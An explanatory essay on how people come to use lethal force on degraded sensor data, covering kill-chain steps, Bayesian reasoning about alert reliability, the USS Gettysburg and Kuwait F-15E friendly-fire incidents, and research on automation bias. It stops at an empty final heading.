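# How people come to use lethal force on poor sensor data and unclear orders

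## How a sensor reading becomes a decision to fire

Armed forces and police base many decisions to use lethal force on sensor data, such as radar returns, camera images, intercepted signals and database records that software has sorted and labelled. The person who gives the order often cannot see the target. A ship's captain sees an aircraft forty miles away as a symbol on a screen, and an officer who approves an air strike may know the building only from an image and a line in a file. Errors in such decisions have killed allied aircrews and airline passengers.

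Soldiers call the steps from sensor reading to shot the kill chain. *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, published by The Lightning Press, lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Air defence needs a finer breakdown because machines do much of the work and mistakes at different steps have different causes.

### From detection to assessment

In the first step, detection, a radar sends out pulses, and software treats any return above a threshold as an object and discards the rest as noise. People choose which area the sensor searches and, on some systems, how sensitive it is. The U.S. Army (2020), in its field manual on air and missile defence, describes a detected object as "of possible military interest but unconfirmed by recognition", so at this point the crew knows only that something may be there. A low threshold fills the screen with returns from birds and waves, while a high one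 causes the software to discard small or low-flying objects before anyone sees them.

Software then joins successive detections into a track, which is the sensor system's record of a moving object, with its position, speed, height and a label. An operator can correct a track or delete it. The software has to infer which detections belong to the same object. When two aircraft cross, it can add the readings of one to the track of the other, and the label then follows the wrong aircraft. The system calculates speed and rate of climb from successive positions, so a few noisy height readings can look like a dive.

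The next step is classification, which determines what kind of object the track represents. The U.S. Army gives the example of establishing that a track is a cruise missile. Software typically compares the track's speed, height and path with stored profiles, and an operator can accept the result or change it. The Army adds a related task, discrimination, which separates real objects from decoys. The margin between possible matches tends to be lost during classification, so a track that fits the missile profile only slightly better than the aircraft profile may appear on the display simply as a missile.

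The crew must also determine whose side the object is on, which the Army calls identification. The main automatic aid is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio exchange in which an aircraft's transponder answers a coded question about its identity. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A missing reply may mean that it is an enemy, but it may also mean that a friendly aircraft has a broken transponder or the wrong code, that the aircraft is civilian and carries no military equipment, or that the receiver on the ground is faulty. People then have to use flight schedules, air corridors and radio calls to judge which explanation is right. The Army wants identification "with high confidence" and early enough for the weapon to work, but in a fast engagement the crew may have to trade confidence against speed. The object's type and identity together make up its threat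 classification.

Once the system has classified an object as a threat, it calculates what the object is heading for, when it will arrive and which launcher could stop it. It then alerts the operator that the object needs a response. The operator either checks the evidence behind the alert or passes the alert on. Unless the designers included some indication of confidence, the alert shows only a label and a countdown, so an alert based on weak evidence looks the same as one based on strong evidence.

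Authorization is the decision that the weapon may fire. An authorized person compares the alert with the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when, against whom and on whose authority force may be used. In an automatic mode, the machine applies settings that people chose beforehand. The U.S. Army tells air-defence commanders to delegate this authority to the lowest level possible. Delegation saves time, but it leaves the decision to people who usually see less of the surrounding airspace than a headquarters does and who depend on a working radio link to learn about the rest.

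The Army defines the engagement as the period from the launch or trigger pull to the impact. Some missiles receive new sensor readings by radio in flight. Others, such as the shoulder-fired Stinger, guide themselves to the target, so the crew's part ends at launch.

The last step is assessment, in which the crew uses its sensors to check whether the object is still flying and decides whether to shoot again. The crew can fire one missile and check the result before firing another, but if time is short it launches two almost together. Assessment checks only whether the weapon worked, so a crew that has destroyed a friendly aircraft will see a successful engagement on its screens until somebody reports the aircraft missing.

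### Three settings

The same steps run at very different speeds, and the speed affects what is scarce. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) argues that the context in which people use a weapon determines what human control it needs, so analysis should start from actual targeting practice. Three contexts matter most for decisions made on poor data.

An air defence crew has minutes or seconds to decide whether to fire. Kelsey Atherton, a journalist who covers military technology, describes the American Patriot missile system in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. A radar detects and identifies targets, a computer control station manages the launch, and the missile flies towards a precalculated intercept point. The system is automated because targets move so fast that waiting for a person to deliberate can mean failing to intercept them.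 The crew's job is to prevent a wrong shot within those same few moments.

A planned strike can take days. Commanders set objectives, analysts develop targets, other staff match weapons to them, a commander decides whether to strike, and a crew plans and flies the mission. Reviewers usually have enough time but often lack fresh information, because each tends to work from the file the previous one passed on. Ten people may approve the same database entry without anyone taking a new look at the building. One planned strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026.

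The situation at a target can also change after a strike is planned. A case study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2018) describes an F-16 crew ordered to strike a military compound with GPS-guided bombs. The find-to-assess cycle repeats during the mission because the actions of soldiers, the enemy and others change the surroundings. The bombs fly to coordinates and cannot detect whether the wrong building is there.

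In armed policing, a camera system or number-plate reader reports a match, a reviewer or dispatcher may pass it on, and officers drive to the place. Words such as "possible" can be lost as the message is passed on. Unlike a radar crew, the officers arrive within sight of the person, so they can look, ask and often wait. They are also close enough to come under fire, and the last part of the decision may take a second or two.

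The U.S. Department of Homeland Security, which employs armed officers, forbids its staff to make arrests, searches or seizures based solely on the output of artificial intelligence. MeriTalk reports in *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* that a revision of the department's January 2025 policy kept this ban but allowed the chief AI officer to waive it where other law and government policy permit. Even without a waiver, a ban on sole reliance does not specify how much other evidence an officer needs.

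### Approving, stopping and taking advice

Writers on the subject call a weapon system "human in the loop" if a person must approve each engagement, and "human on the loop" if a person can only stop an engagement that the machine has begun. If the person does nothing, the weapon fires only in the second kind of system.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) makes nearly the same distinction. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Horowitz points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that American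 policy does not require a human in the loop.

Some weapons can either fire automatically or leave the decision to a person. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone that its maker Anduril markets with an "operator on the loop". The drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Under the Army rules that Brookings cites, Patriot missile crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, where a person decides whether and when to fire. They may use either mode against ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, and they typically use automatic.

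Because the permitted mode depends on the threat classification, a system that misclassifies an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile can also allow the mode with the weaker human check. The engineering psychologist John Hawley, who took part in the U.S. Army's studies of Patriot, wrote in 2017 that people are "very poor" at the monitoring and intervention that supervising such a system requires.

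The other distinction is between weapons that select targets and software that recommends them. The U.S. Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific target group for engagement. A weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if it finds, tracks, identifies and prioritizes potential targets, and even times the shot, as long as the operator decides which of them to engage. The term "specific target group" is imprecise. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm against a particular tank formation twenty minutes after aerial reconnaissance spotted it, but the formation has scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks in the area.

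A decision-support system is software that sorts data and recommends a classification, target or action for a person to accept or reject. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so a program that only proposes a list of buildings to bomb appears to fall outside it. Just Security finds it similarly unclear where AI that proposes courses of action to commanders would fit. Yet the officer who accepts a proposed building and the operator who accepts a proposed missile track face much the same problem, since each needs grounds for agreeing with a machine's conclusion. The official categories are based on who makes the selection and do not address how much that person knows.

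### Four conditions of human oversight

Human oversight of a use of force exists when the person who approves or supervises it has the authority to refuse, and the time, information and competence to judge. They must have enough time to examine the evidence and still change the outcome. They must have evidence about whether the machine's label is correct that doesn't come from the label itself, the skill to read that evidence, and knowledge of how the system tends to fail. They must also be able to refuse without first proving the machine wrong, and their refusal must take effect. If the person lacks any of these, their approval is nominal.

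*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) also names four conditions for effective oversight: causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Causal power corresponds roughly to authority to refuse, and knowledge to information. The paper leaves competence out of the definition because competence only makes a person more likely to meet the conditions, and it treats time pressure as a threat to them. An overseer with only a few seconds may not learn enough about the situation, or may not manage to press an override that is available for a split second.

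For lethal force, there is a practical reason to treat time and competence as separate conditions. Investigators can establish how many seconds a crew had and what training it had received, but self-control and intention are much harder to determine afterwards. The drawback is that the definition then leaves out exhaustion, boredom and eagerness to fire, any of which can ruin a decision that meets the four conditions.

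Authority is the easiest of the four to fake. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. They also suggest that people who must file a report whenever they overrule the system may stop overruling it. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had such a choice. These feelings don't measure how well anyone decided, but they suggest that taking away a person's power to refuse may also weaken their sense of knowing what is going on.

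### An invented case

Suppose a warship is sailing through a strait during a political crisis. Its radar picks up an aircraft 48 nautical miles away, flying towards the ship at 480 knots, or 8 miles a minute. The captain wants to fire, if at all, before the aircraft comes within 16 miles, which leaves four minutes to decide.

The ship's IFF equipment sends its coded question and receives no reply. After a minute, two height readings in a row are each lower than the one before, and an arrow on the display turns downwards. After two minutes, a listening device picks up a radar signal from the same direction as the track. Both attack and patrol aircraft carry that type of radar, and the device gives a bearing but no distance. The ship radios a warning and gets no answer. The software changes the track's label from "unknown" to "hostile", raises an alert and recommends a missile. Two and a half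 minutes have passed, and the captain has ninety seconds to decide whether to fire.

Four signs suggest that the aircraft is hostile, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. A single electrical fault on a civilian aircraft would silence both its transponder and its radio. The drop in height may be noise in the data, and the radar signal may come from another aircraft farther away on the same bearing. These reasons for doubt are spread among three operators, while the captain's screen shows only a label and an arrow.

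The captain has the authority to hold fire and some time to use it, but lacks information. Getting that information depends on someone being competent enough to distrust the arrow that shows the aircraft descending. Asking the radar operator whether the aircraft is still descending takes five seconds. The operator opens the height history and finds the aircraft level. This removes one sign of an attack, but the aircraft still does not answer and is now less than 28 miles away.

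## What an alert is worth when the data are poor

The radar operator in the invented case could disprove the descent because the ship's equipment had stored the earlier heights. Many faults leave no such record. Degraded data may be missing, noisy, misaligned, attached to the wrong object or out of date, and a crew's chance of noticing depends heavily on which of these five faults is present.

### Which faults show on the screen

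When a sensor never picks up an object, the screen looks the same as it would if the sky were empty. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone hit Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers. Radar did not detect it and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), which relays the Associated Press's account of the Army investigation. Missing data are easier to notice when an existing track disappears. A blank identification field is also visible, but, like any missing IFF reply, it can have several causes.

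A display that shows only a trend hides noise that an operator could see in the past readings, where the values jump about. Suppose an aircraft is flying level and two height readings are taken four seconds apart, the first 200 feet too high and the second 200 feet too low. The software will calculate a descent of 6,000 feet a minute, and the trend arrow will look the same as it would for a real dive.

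A misaligned sensor measures accurately, but from the wrong starting point. If a crew sets a radar's north 10 degrees off, an aircraft 40 miles away appears about 7 miles from its true position. That error can make an airliner inside a ten-mile-wide corridor appear to be outside it. Every track still looks smooth and plausible, so the crew can only catch the error by checking the display against an independent reference, such as a coastline or a second radar. A misaligned radar was one of the errors that led Iran to shoot down Flight PS752, a Ukrainian airliner, in 2020.

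Data attached to the wrong object are just as hard to spot, because when two tracks cross and swap labels, both symbols still look normal. Sometimes a contradiction reveals the swap, such as a "helicopter" flying at 500 knots, but two jets with similar speeds can swap labels without creating any contradiction.

Out-of-date data were accurate when they were recorded. The aircraft in the invented case flies four miles in thirty seconds, so a position thirty seconds old is four miles off. The operator can tell how old the position is if the display shows the time of the last update. Entries in a target database can stay wrong for years, and the strike on the school in Minab was based on an out-of-date record.

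Designers can fairly easily show a crew how noisy or old its data are by displaying past readings and the time of each one. To catch misalignment and swapped labels, the crew needs a check from outside the system that made the error.

### Why most alerts about rare threats are false

A system with excellent data will still produce mostly false alerts if the base rate, the share of real threats among all the objects it checks, is low enough. The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

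Suppose a system examines 100,000 tracks, of which 1 in 1,000 is hostile. It raises an alert for 99% of the hostile tracks and 1% of the harmless ones. The 100 hostile tracks produce 99 alerts, and the 99,900 harmless ones produce 999. The system classifies 99% of all tracks correctly, but only 99 of its 1,098 alerts, or about 9%, are right.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general result. Let b be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate:

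P(hostile, given an alert) = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Now let the data get worse, so that detection falls to 90% and false alarms rise to 5%. The system produces 90 correct alerts and 4,995 false ones, and the chance that an alert is right drops to about 1.8%. The two changes do very unequal damage to the value of an alert. Lower detection removes 9 correct alerts, whereas the extra false alarms add almost 4,000 wrong ones. (For the people under attack, of course, the 10 missed attackers may matter most.)

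The calculation is often easier in odds. Before any alert, the odds that a track is hostile are 1 to 999. An alert multiplies them by d/f, which is 99 for the good system and 18 for the poor one. If a second, independent source of the same poor quality also raises an alert, it multiplies the odds by 18 again, and the probability that the track is hostile rises from 1.8% to about 24%. A third such alert would raise it to about 85%.

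Checking an alert against a second source only works if the two sources make their mistakes for different reasons. Suppose the second source repeats half of the first one's false alarms because the same flocks of birds trigger both. About 2,500 false alerts then pass the second check alongside 81 correct ones, so the probability that an alert passing both checks is correct is only about 3%. A second screen fed by the same sensor repeats every false alarm and adds no evidence. Two officers in different rooms who each see "hostile" on such screens will feel that they have two pieces of evidence when they have only one.

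The base rate also changes. If 1 track in 10 is hostile, as might happen during a raid, an alert from the poor system is right about 67% of the time, compared with 1.8% on the quiet day, even though the system and its label are the same. The crew has to estimate the base rate from what it knows about the aircraft in the area, and that rate can change within minutes when a raid ends or friendly aircraft return.

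### How accurate the machines are in bad conditions

Detection and false-alarm rates come from tests, which may be easier than conditions in the field. The most quoted figures for military image recognition concern Maven, the US programme that uses AI to find objects such as vehicles in aerial and satellite images. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in February 2024 that soldiers of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven was correct about 60% of the time, falling to around 30% in snow.

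The 60% figure describes software from early 2024 or before, and image recognition has improved since, so it is a poor guide to Maven's accuracy in 2026. In August 2024, Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that about 20 people in the same corps could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Her comparison measures staffing and speed, but doesn't show how many of the targets were correct.

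Better software doesn't automatically prevent confident errors. In December 2021, Defense One published Major General Daniel Simpson's account of an Air Force experiment from that year. He said engineers had trained a target-recognition program on images of a single missile seen at a slant. When they gave it images of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. Displaying the confidence score would have made this worse, because the same training produced both the score and the errors.

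None of these percentages is enough to work out what an alert is worth. "Correctly identifies a tank 60% of the time" sounds like a detection rate, but Bayes' rule also requires the false alarm rate and the base rate. If snow halves detection and leaves false alarms unchanged, each alert carries half as much evidence as before. An overall accuracy figure can mislead, because a program that labelled all 100,000 invented tracks harmless would be 99.9% accurate and would miss every attacker.

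### How sure a crew must be before it fires

Knowing that an alert has a 24% chance of being right doesn't yet tell a commander what to do. That depends on what each mistake would cost. Let P be the probability that the object is hostile, C_false the cost of striking a non-threat and C_miss the cost of sparing a threat. Firing goes wrong if the object is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × C_false. Holding fire goes wrong if the object is hostile, so its expected cost is P × C_miss. Firing has the lower expected cost when

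(1 − P) × C_false < P × C_miss

which rearranges to

P > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If sparing a threat and striking a non-threat are equally bad, the threshold for firing is 50%. It falls to 10% if sparing a threat is nine times as bad as striking a non-threat, and rises to 90% if the reverse is true. A captain who thinks a hit on the ship would be 56 times as bad as shooting down an innocent aircraft would fire on the 1.8% alert, knowing that it is almost certainly false.

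Fear of attack therefore affects the decision in two ways. It raises C_miss, which lowers the threshold, and it raises the crew's estimate of P. Either change may be justified, but when a single frightening report causes both, a weak alert can exceed the threshold without any new evidence about the object itself. A low threshold also doesn't help when data are missing. At Port Shuaiba the defenders had no alert to act on, so they would not have fired at that drone however low their threshold was.

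People tend to set C_false too low as well, by counting only the aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There*, a 1993 study for the US Congress, points out that weapons aimed at friends are not aimed at the enemy, and that friendly fire has a greater psychological effect than similar enemy fire. It reproduces an Army list of the effects on units that have suffered friendly fire, including hesitation, loss of initiative and loss of confidence in leaders. Some of these effects would slow the next decision to fire when speed is needed.

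The formula also assumes that the crew must fire now or never. Usually they can spend some seconds on another radio call or a look at the height history. While that is still safe, a quick check that might change the decision is nearly always better than firing at once. The threshold applies only at the last moment when the weapon can still work.

The law of armed conflict requires more than this calculation. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty on the protection of civilians in war, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. The formula includes neither duty and takes P as given. It also doesn't limit how heavily people may weigh their own safety against the lives of strangers, so a captain who values the ship a thousand times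 more than an airliner could "justify" firing at a probability of 0.1%. The law does weigh harm against advantage, but as a separate step. Once the target is a military objective, the commander must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. No treaty states a percentage of certainty, and lawyers disagree about how much doubt is too much.

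These rules protect civilians. When a crew fires on its own side, its superiors mostly judge the decision by military standards of competence.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The first missile destroyed a jet moments after its two crew members ejected. The second missed the other jet by about 100 feet. The ship also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it. Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier's strike group, which had come to the Red Sea to fight the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen. The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles.

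The Navy published a heavily redacted investigation a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes it at length on the ship's equipment, and Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds the timing. Four systems that should have helped the crew recognize the jets had faults or gaps.

| System | What it should supply | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
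| IFF | Coded replies from friendly aircraft | Intermittent faults: old replies stayed on the display, replies in one military mode did not appear, and replies did not match up with tracks |
| Link 16, a radio data network | Positions and identities that ships and aircraft report about themselves | Performance was poor for weeks, and the network was down that evening from about 6 to just after 9 |
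| SPY-1, the ship's main radar | The ship's own view of the airspace | The ship cut back its coverage for a helicopter landing, until shortly before the shots |
| E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft | A second view from above | Its radar had problems |

The IFF faults alone degraded the data in at least three ways: replies were out of date, missing, or not matched to the right object. Link 16 had been back for more than two hours when the ship fired at about 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, but the investigation still lists a problem with the network's position-and-identity messages among the ship's deficiencies that night.

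Many people knew about some of these problems. Several of the ship's watchstanders, the sailors who man the consoles in shifts, told investigators that the IFF failed often. Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation before its release, reported that the Navy had found "significant degradation" in the ship's main system for sharing data with other units early in the deployment. Air Force Times describes a series of IFF breakdowns that the strike group left essentially unaddressed. But the crew did not properly report the failures up the chain of command, according to TWZ, and a new shift had just taken over in the combat information center, the room from which the crew fights. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators were unaware of the IFF malfunction. The investigators concluded that the captain had "the ability to have understood and mitigated" the deficiencies,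 which is a weaker finding than that he knew about them.

This ignorance matters because a blank IFF field is much weaker evidence of a missile when the IFF is faulty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 track in 10 is a missile, the rest are friendly aircraft, and missiles never reply. If the IFF works and only 2% of friendly aircraft show no reply, a track with no reply has about an 85% chance of being a missile. If the IFF is faulty and 60% of friendly aircraft show no reply, the chance is about 16%. The screen looks the same in both cases. The watch team read it as if the IFF worked, and the investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

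The crew also had the wrong base rate. Observers on the ship thought all friendly aircraft had already landed, which left few innocent explanations for an unknown contact. Gettysburg had played no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) quotes the finding that members of the watch team did not understand the plan for the aircraft's return. The cruiser had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the strike group. When the Houthis struck back sooner than the crew expected, commanders sent jets from the strike to hunt drones and missiles. The change surprised the captain, who called his superiors to voice concern. Friendly fighters and the ship's missiles would now be operating in the same airspace. In 1993, the Office of Technology Assessment had singled out that combination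 as one where the danger of fratricide is the main limit on tactics.

The firing formula alone probably wouldn't have ruled out the shots. A cruiser carries more than 300 people and a Super Hornet two, so even a 16% chance of an incoming missile could justify firing if there were no time left to check. But the investigators found that watchstanders across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. The investigators judged the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given the "totality of information" available to him. They also found that he had lost awareness of the situation and that his team was unable to help him regain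 it.

No one outside the ship stopped it either. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the strike group's battle watch captain, the officer running its watch, gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute, so only a very quick order could have prevented even the second shot. The investigators thought the admiral in charge should have prevented it.

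The accounts differ on how much blame the equipment deserves. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary, lists as causes too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that nobody on the cruiser challenged the mistake firmly enough. It does not mention the IFF. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the IFF and radar faults it then describes. The Navy's spending suggests that the faults mattered. A senior officer told reporters that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system on its cruisers and destroyers. Another said that the IFF problem had turned up "across the board", well beyond one cruiser.

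A crew that knew its IFF was failing could have doubted every "unknown" label and looked for another way to identify the contact. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

Much less is known about an incident with heavier losses fourteen months later. At about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, the morning after the drone hit Port Shuaiba, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15E fighters over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command, which ran the American campaign against Iran, said Kuwaiti air defences had hit the jets by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, according to Ryan's AVweb report,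 *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*.

That statement left open whether the missiles came from the ground or from another aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who believed that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible. The Wall Street Journal had the same account from three sources. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* describes the account as unconfirmed but consistent with the damage to one of the jets. By May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) was stating the F/A-18's role as fact while covering a study by the Congressional Research Service, which works from open sources and sees no classified damage assessments. An updated version of that study, *U.S. Aircraft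 Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), records only that Central Command reported three F-15Es destroyed by friendly fire. The F/A-18 account is probably true, but the number of articles repeating it adds little support, since several may rely on the same few officials.

Sandboxx's *American F-15 pilot was shot down twice during Operation Epic Fury* relays a report that the F-15Es were defending Kuwaiti airspace against Iranian drones when they were hit. If so, the Kuwaiti pilot was looking for attackers in airspace where allies were looking for the same attackers. The shootdowns came a day after the deaths at Port Shuaiba, but that timing is not evidence that the deaths lowered anyone's threshold for firing. The public record does not establish what the pilot saw on his instruments, whether he sent an IFF query or who cleared him to fire, so the shootdowns cannot yet count as a case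 of either degraded data or misplaced trust in a machine.

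## Why people accept a machine's wrong classification

To tell whether someone trusted a machine too much, an investigator has to know what else that person could have seen. Suppose two captains each fire on an airliner because their ship's software has labelled it hostile. One could have asked for the height record, which showed the aircraft flying level, while the other had only the label because the height record had failed. Only the first captain shows automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, even against contrary evidence.

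Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, count evidence as accessible if someone with the right training, making a full effort, could recognize that it contradicts the machine. Information that would take unreasonable work to reach doesn't count. They also exclude errors caused by an impossible workload. Automation bias therefore describes only people who had roughly the time, information and competence that real oversight requires. If an officer approves a target in seconds because the job allows no more time, the approval is nominal, and calling it automation bias blames the wrong person.

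People make an error of commission when they act on a machine's wrong advice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1992 flight-simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and others, in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Although other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, 75% of the pilots who used it shut down the healthy engine, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist. People make an error of omission when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an autopilot lets an aircraft drift from its altitude and the pilot doesn't notice that the altimeter no longer matches the flight plan.

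### Complacency, justified reliance and obedience

Complacency is poor monitoring. Psychologists measure it by comparing how many malfunctions people detect when a machine does a task and when they do it by hand. A complacent operator can work many shifts without harm, because poor monitoring leads to a wrong decision only when something malfunctions. Automation bias appears in the decision itself. The two overlap in practice, because an operator who has stopped watching the instruments will also miss evidence against the machine's classification.

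Justified reliance on a machine can lead to the same wrong answer as automation bias. Suppose an operator is 70% sure that an aircraft is friendly, and software that is right 90% of the time, for friends and enemies alike, labels it hostile. If the operator and the software make their mistakes independently, the label multiplies the odds that the aircraft is hostile by nine, from 3:7 to 27:7, or a probability of about 79%. The operator should now believe that the aircraft is probably hostile. In about one in five such cases, that belief will be wrong and will look like automation bias in hindsight. If the software were right only 60% of the time, the same label would raise the probability to just 39%, and an operator who accepted it would be trusting it too much. An investigator can't distinguish these cases from a single error without also knowing the machine's record and what the operator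 knew of it.

Some people follow a machine because their organization makes them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out that if standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause of an error lies with the senior officers responsible for those procedures. Less direct pressure can have the same effect. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think tools for predicting reoffending were particularly reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced the professional risk of their decisions. Teaching these people to spot the software's mistakes would change little, since they already doubt it.

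### Weak and strong bias

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into weak and strong forms. In the weak form, which they treat as negligence, a person follows the machine's output, or lack of output, without looking at accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, which they treat as deference, the person has taken in that evidence and follows the machine anyway. Deference here means giving a judgement more credit than one's own simply because of its source.

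One study cited as an example of weak bias tested a simulated prescribing system on 120 final-year medical students. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the software increased errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8%, compared with using no software. This was partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have shown the advice was wrong.

An experiment by Rosbach and others has been cited as evidence of strong automation bias. In it, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in images, with and without AI. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the experts replaced their own assessment with the software's. This improved the estimate 29 times and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one 38 times, or in about 7% of the 560 estimates. Time pressure didn't make these harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting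 errors larger.

A sceptic could say that the pathologists, being unsure, sensibly gave weight to software that had served them well. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do, however confident the user is. They imagine a loan officer who is unsure about an applicant with irregular income. The officer knows that the software's training data contained few such people, but accepts its "high-risk" label because the software is usually right. His uncertainty doesn't excuse him, because he had a specific reason to distrust the software in this case. This argument is less convincing for the pathologists, who would have done slightly better to ignore the AI whenever it disagreed with them but could not have known that beforehand.

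A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and others is better evidence that the source of advice matters in itself. Participants studied a stranger's record in a trust game and judged how likely the stranger was to cooperate. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, and 44% did so when they received encouragement to cooperate that was labelled as AI-generated. The same encouragement from a human expert had no significant effect.

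The distinction helps anyone investigating a shooting work out what the operator lacked. An operator who never opened the height history needed a reason to look, while one who saw level flight and still believed the "hostile" label needed a reason to trust their own reading. The operators who had just come on shift on USS Gettysburg did not know about the IFF malfunction, so if their reliance on IFF was bias at all, it was probably the weak kind.

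### Why people defer to machines

Linda Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues, who ran many of the early experiments on automation bias, attributed it mainly to the effort people save by accepting a label instead of checking it. In their 2000 study, a belief that computers make better decisions was only weakly related to errors of commission. In their earlier work, where participants could easily see all the relevant data, that belief strongly predicted who would follow the computer against the data. Saving effort therefore seems to matter most when contrary evidence is hard to reach, and belief in the machine's authority seems to matter most when that evidence is easy to see. This fits the division into weak and strong bias fairly well.

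An operator who is also answering the radio and watching six other tracks has less attention to spare for checking the evidence behind one label. But a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found automation bias in single tasks too, such as looking for cancer in scans, although researchers had once thought of it mainly as a multitasking problem. Taking other duties away from an operator may help, but it won't remove the bias.

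Many people assume that a machine will do a job better than a person before they have seen it work. In a 2002 study by Mary Dzindolet and others, most participants expected an automated aid to outperform a human one by a wide margin. Seeing the aid make mistakes can lower people's trust in it, but trust rose again when the researchers explained why the aid might err, even though participants knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 1998 experiment in which 84 students read identical reasoning and rated it as more objective and rational when they thought a computer had produced it.

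People may also check less when they feel only partly responsible for the result. Skitka and her colleagues found that participants made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or for their accuracy. Having to answer for a different part of the job, a tracking task, didn't help. An air-defence operator shares responsibility with the software's designers and with several officers. The experiment suggests that such an operator will check more carefully if they have to answer for the accuracy of the classification.

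People can also keep making a machine's errors after they stop using it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which participants accepted noticeably wrong recommendations from a biased AI system, and attributes this to both saved effort and a belief that AI is trustworthy. In one experiment, participants who had worked with the system made no fewer errors after the researchers took it away, and the bias spread to ambiguous cases. If radar operators learn in the same way, an operator who has spent months with a program is a poor independent check on it, even when the program is switched off.

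### Why steady accuracy can make errors harder to catch

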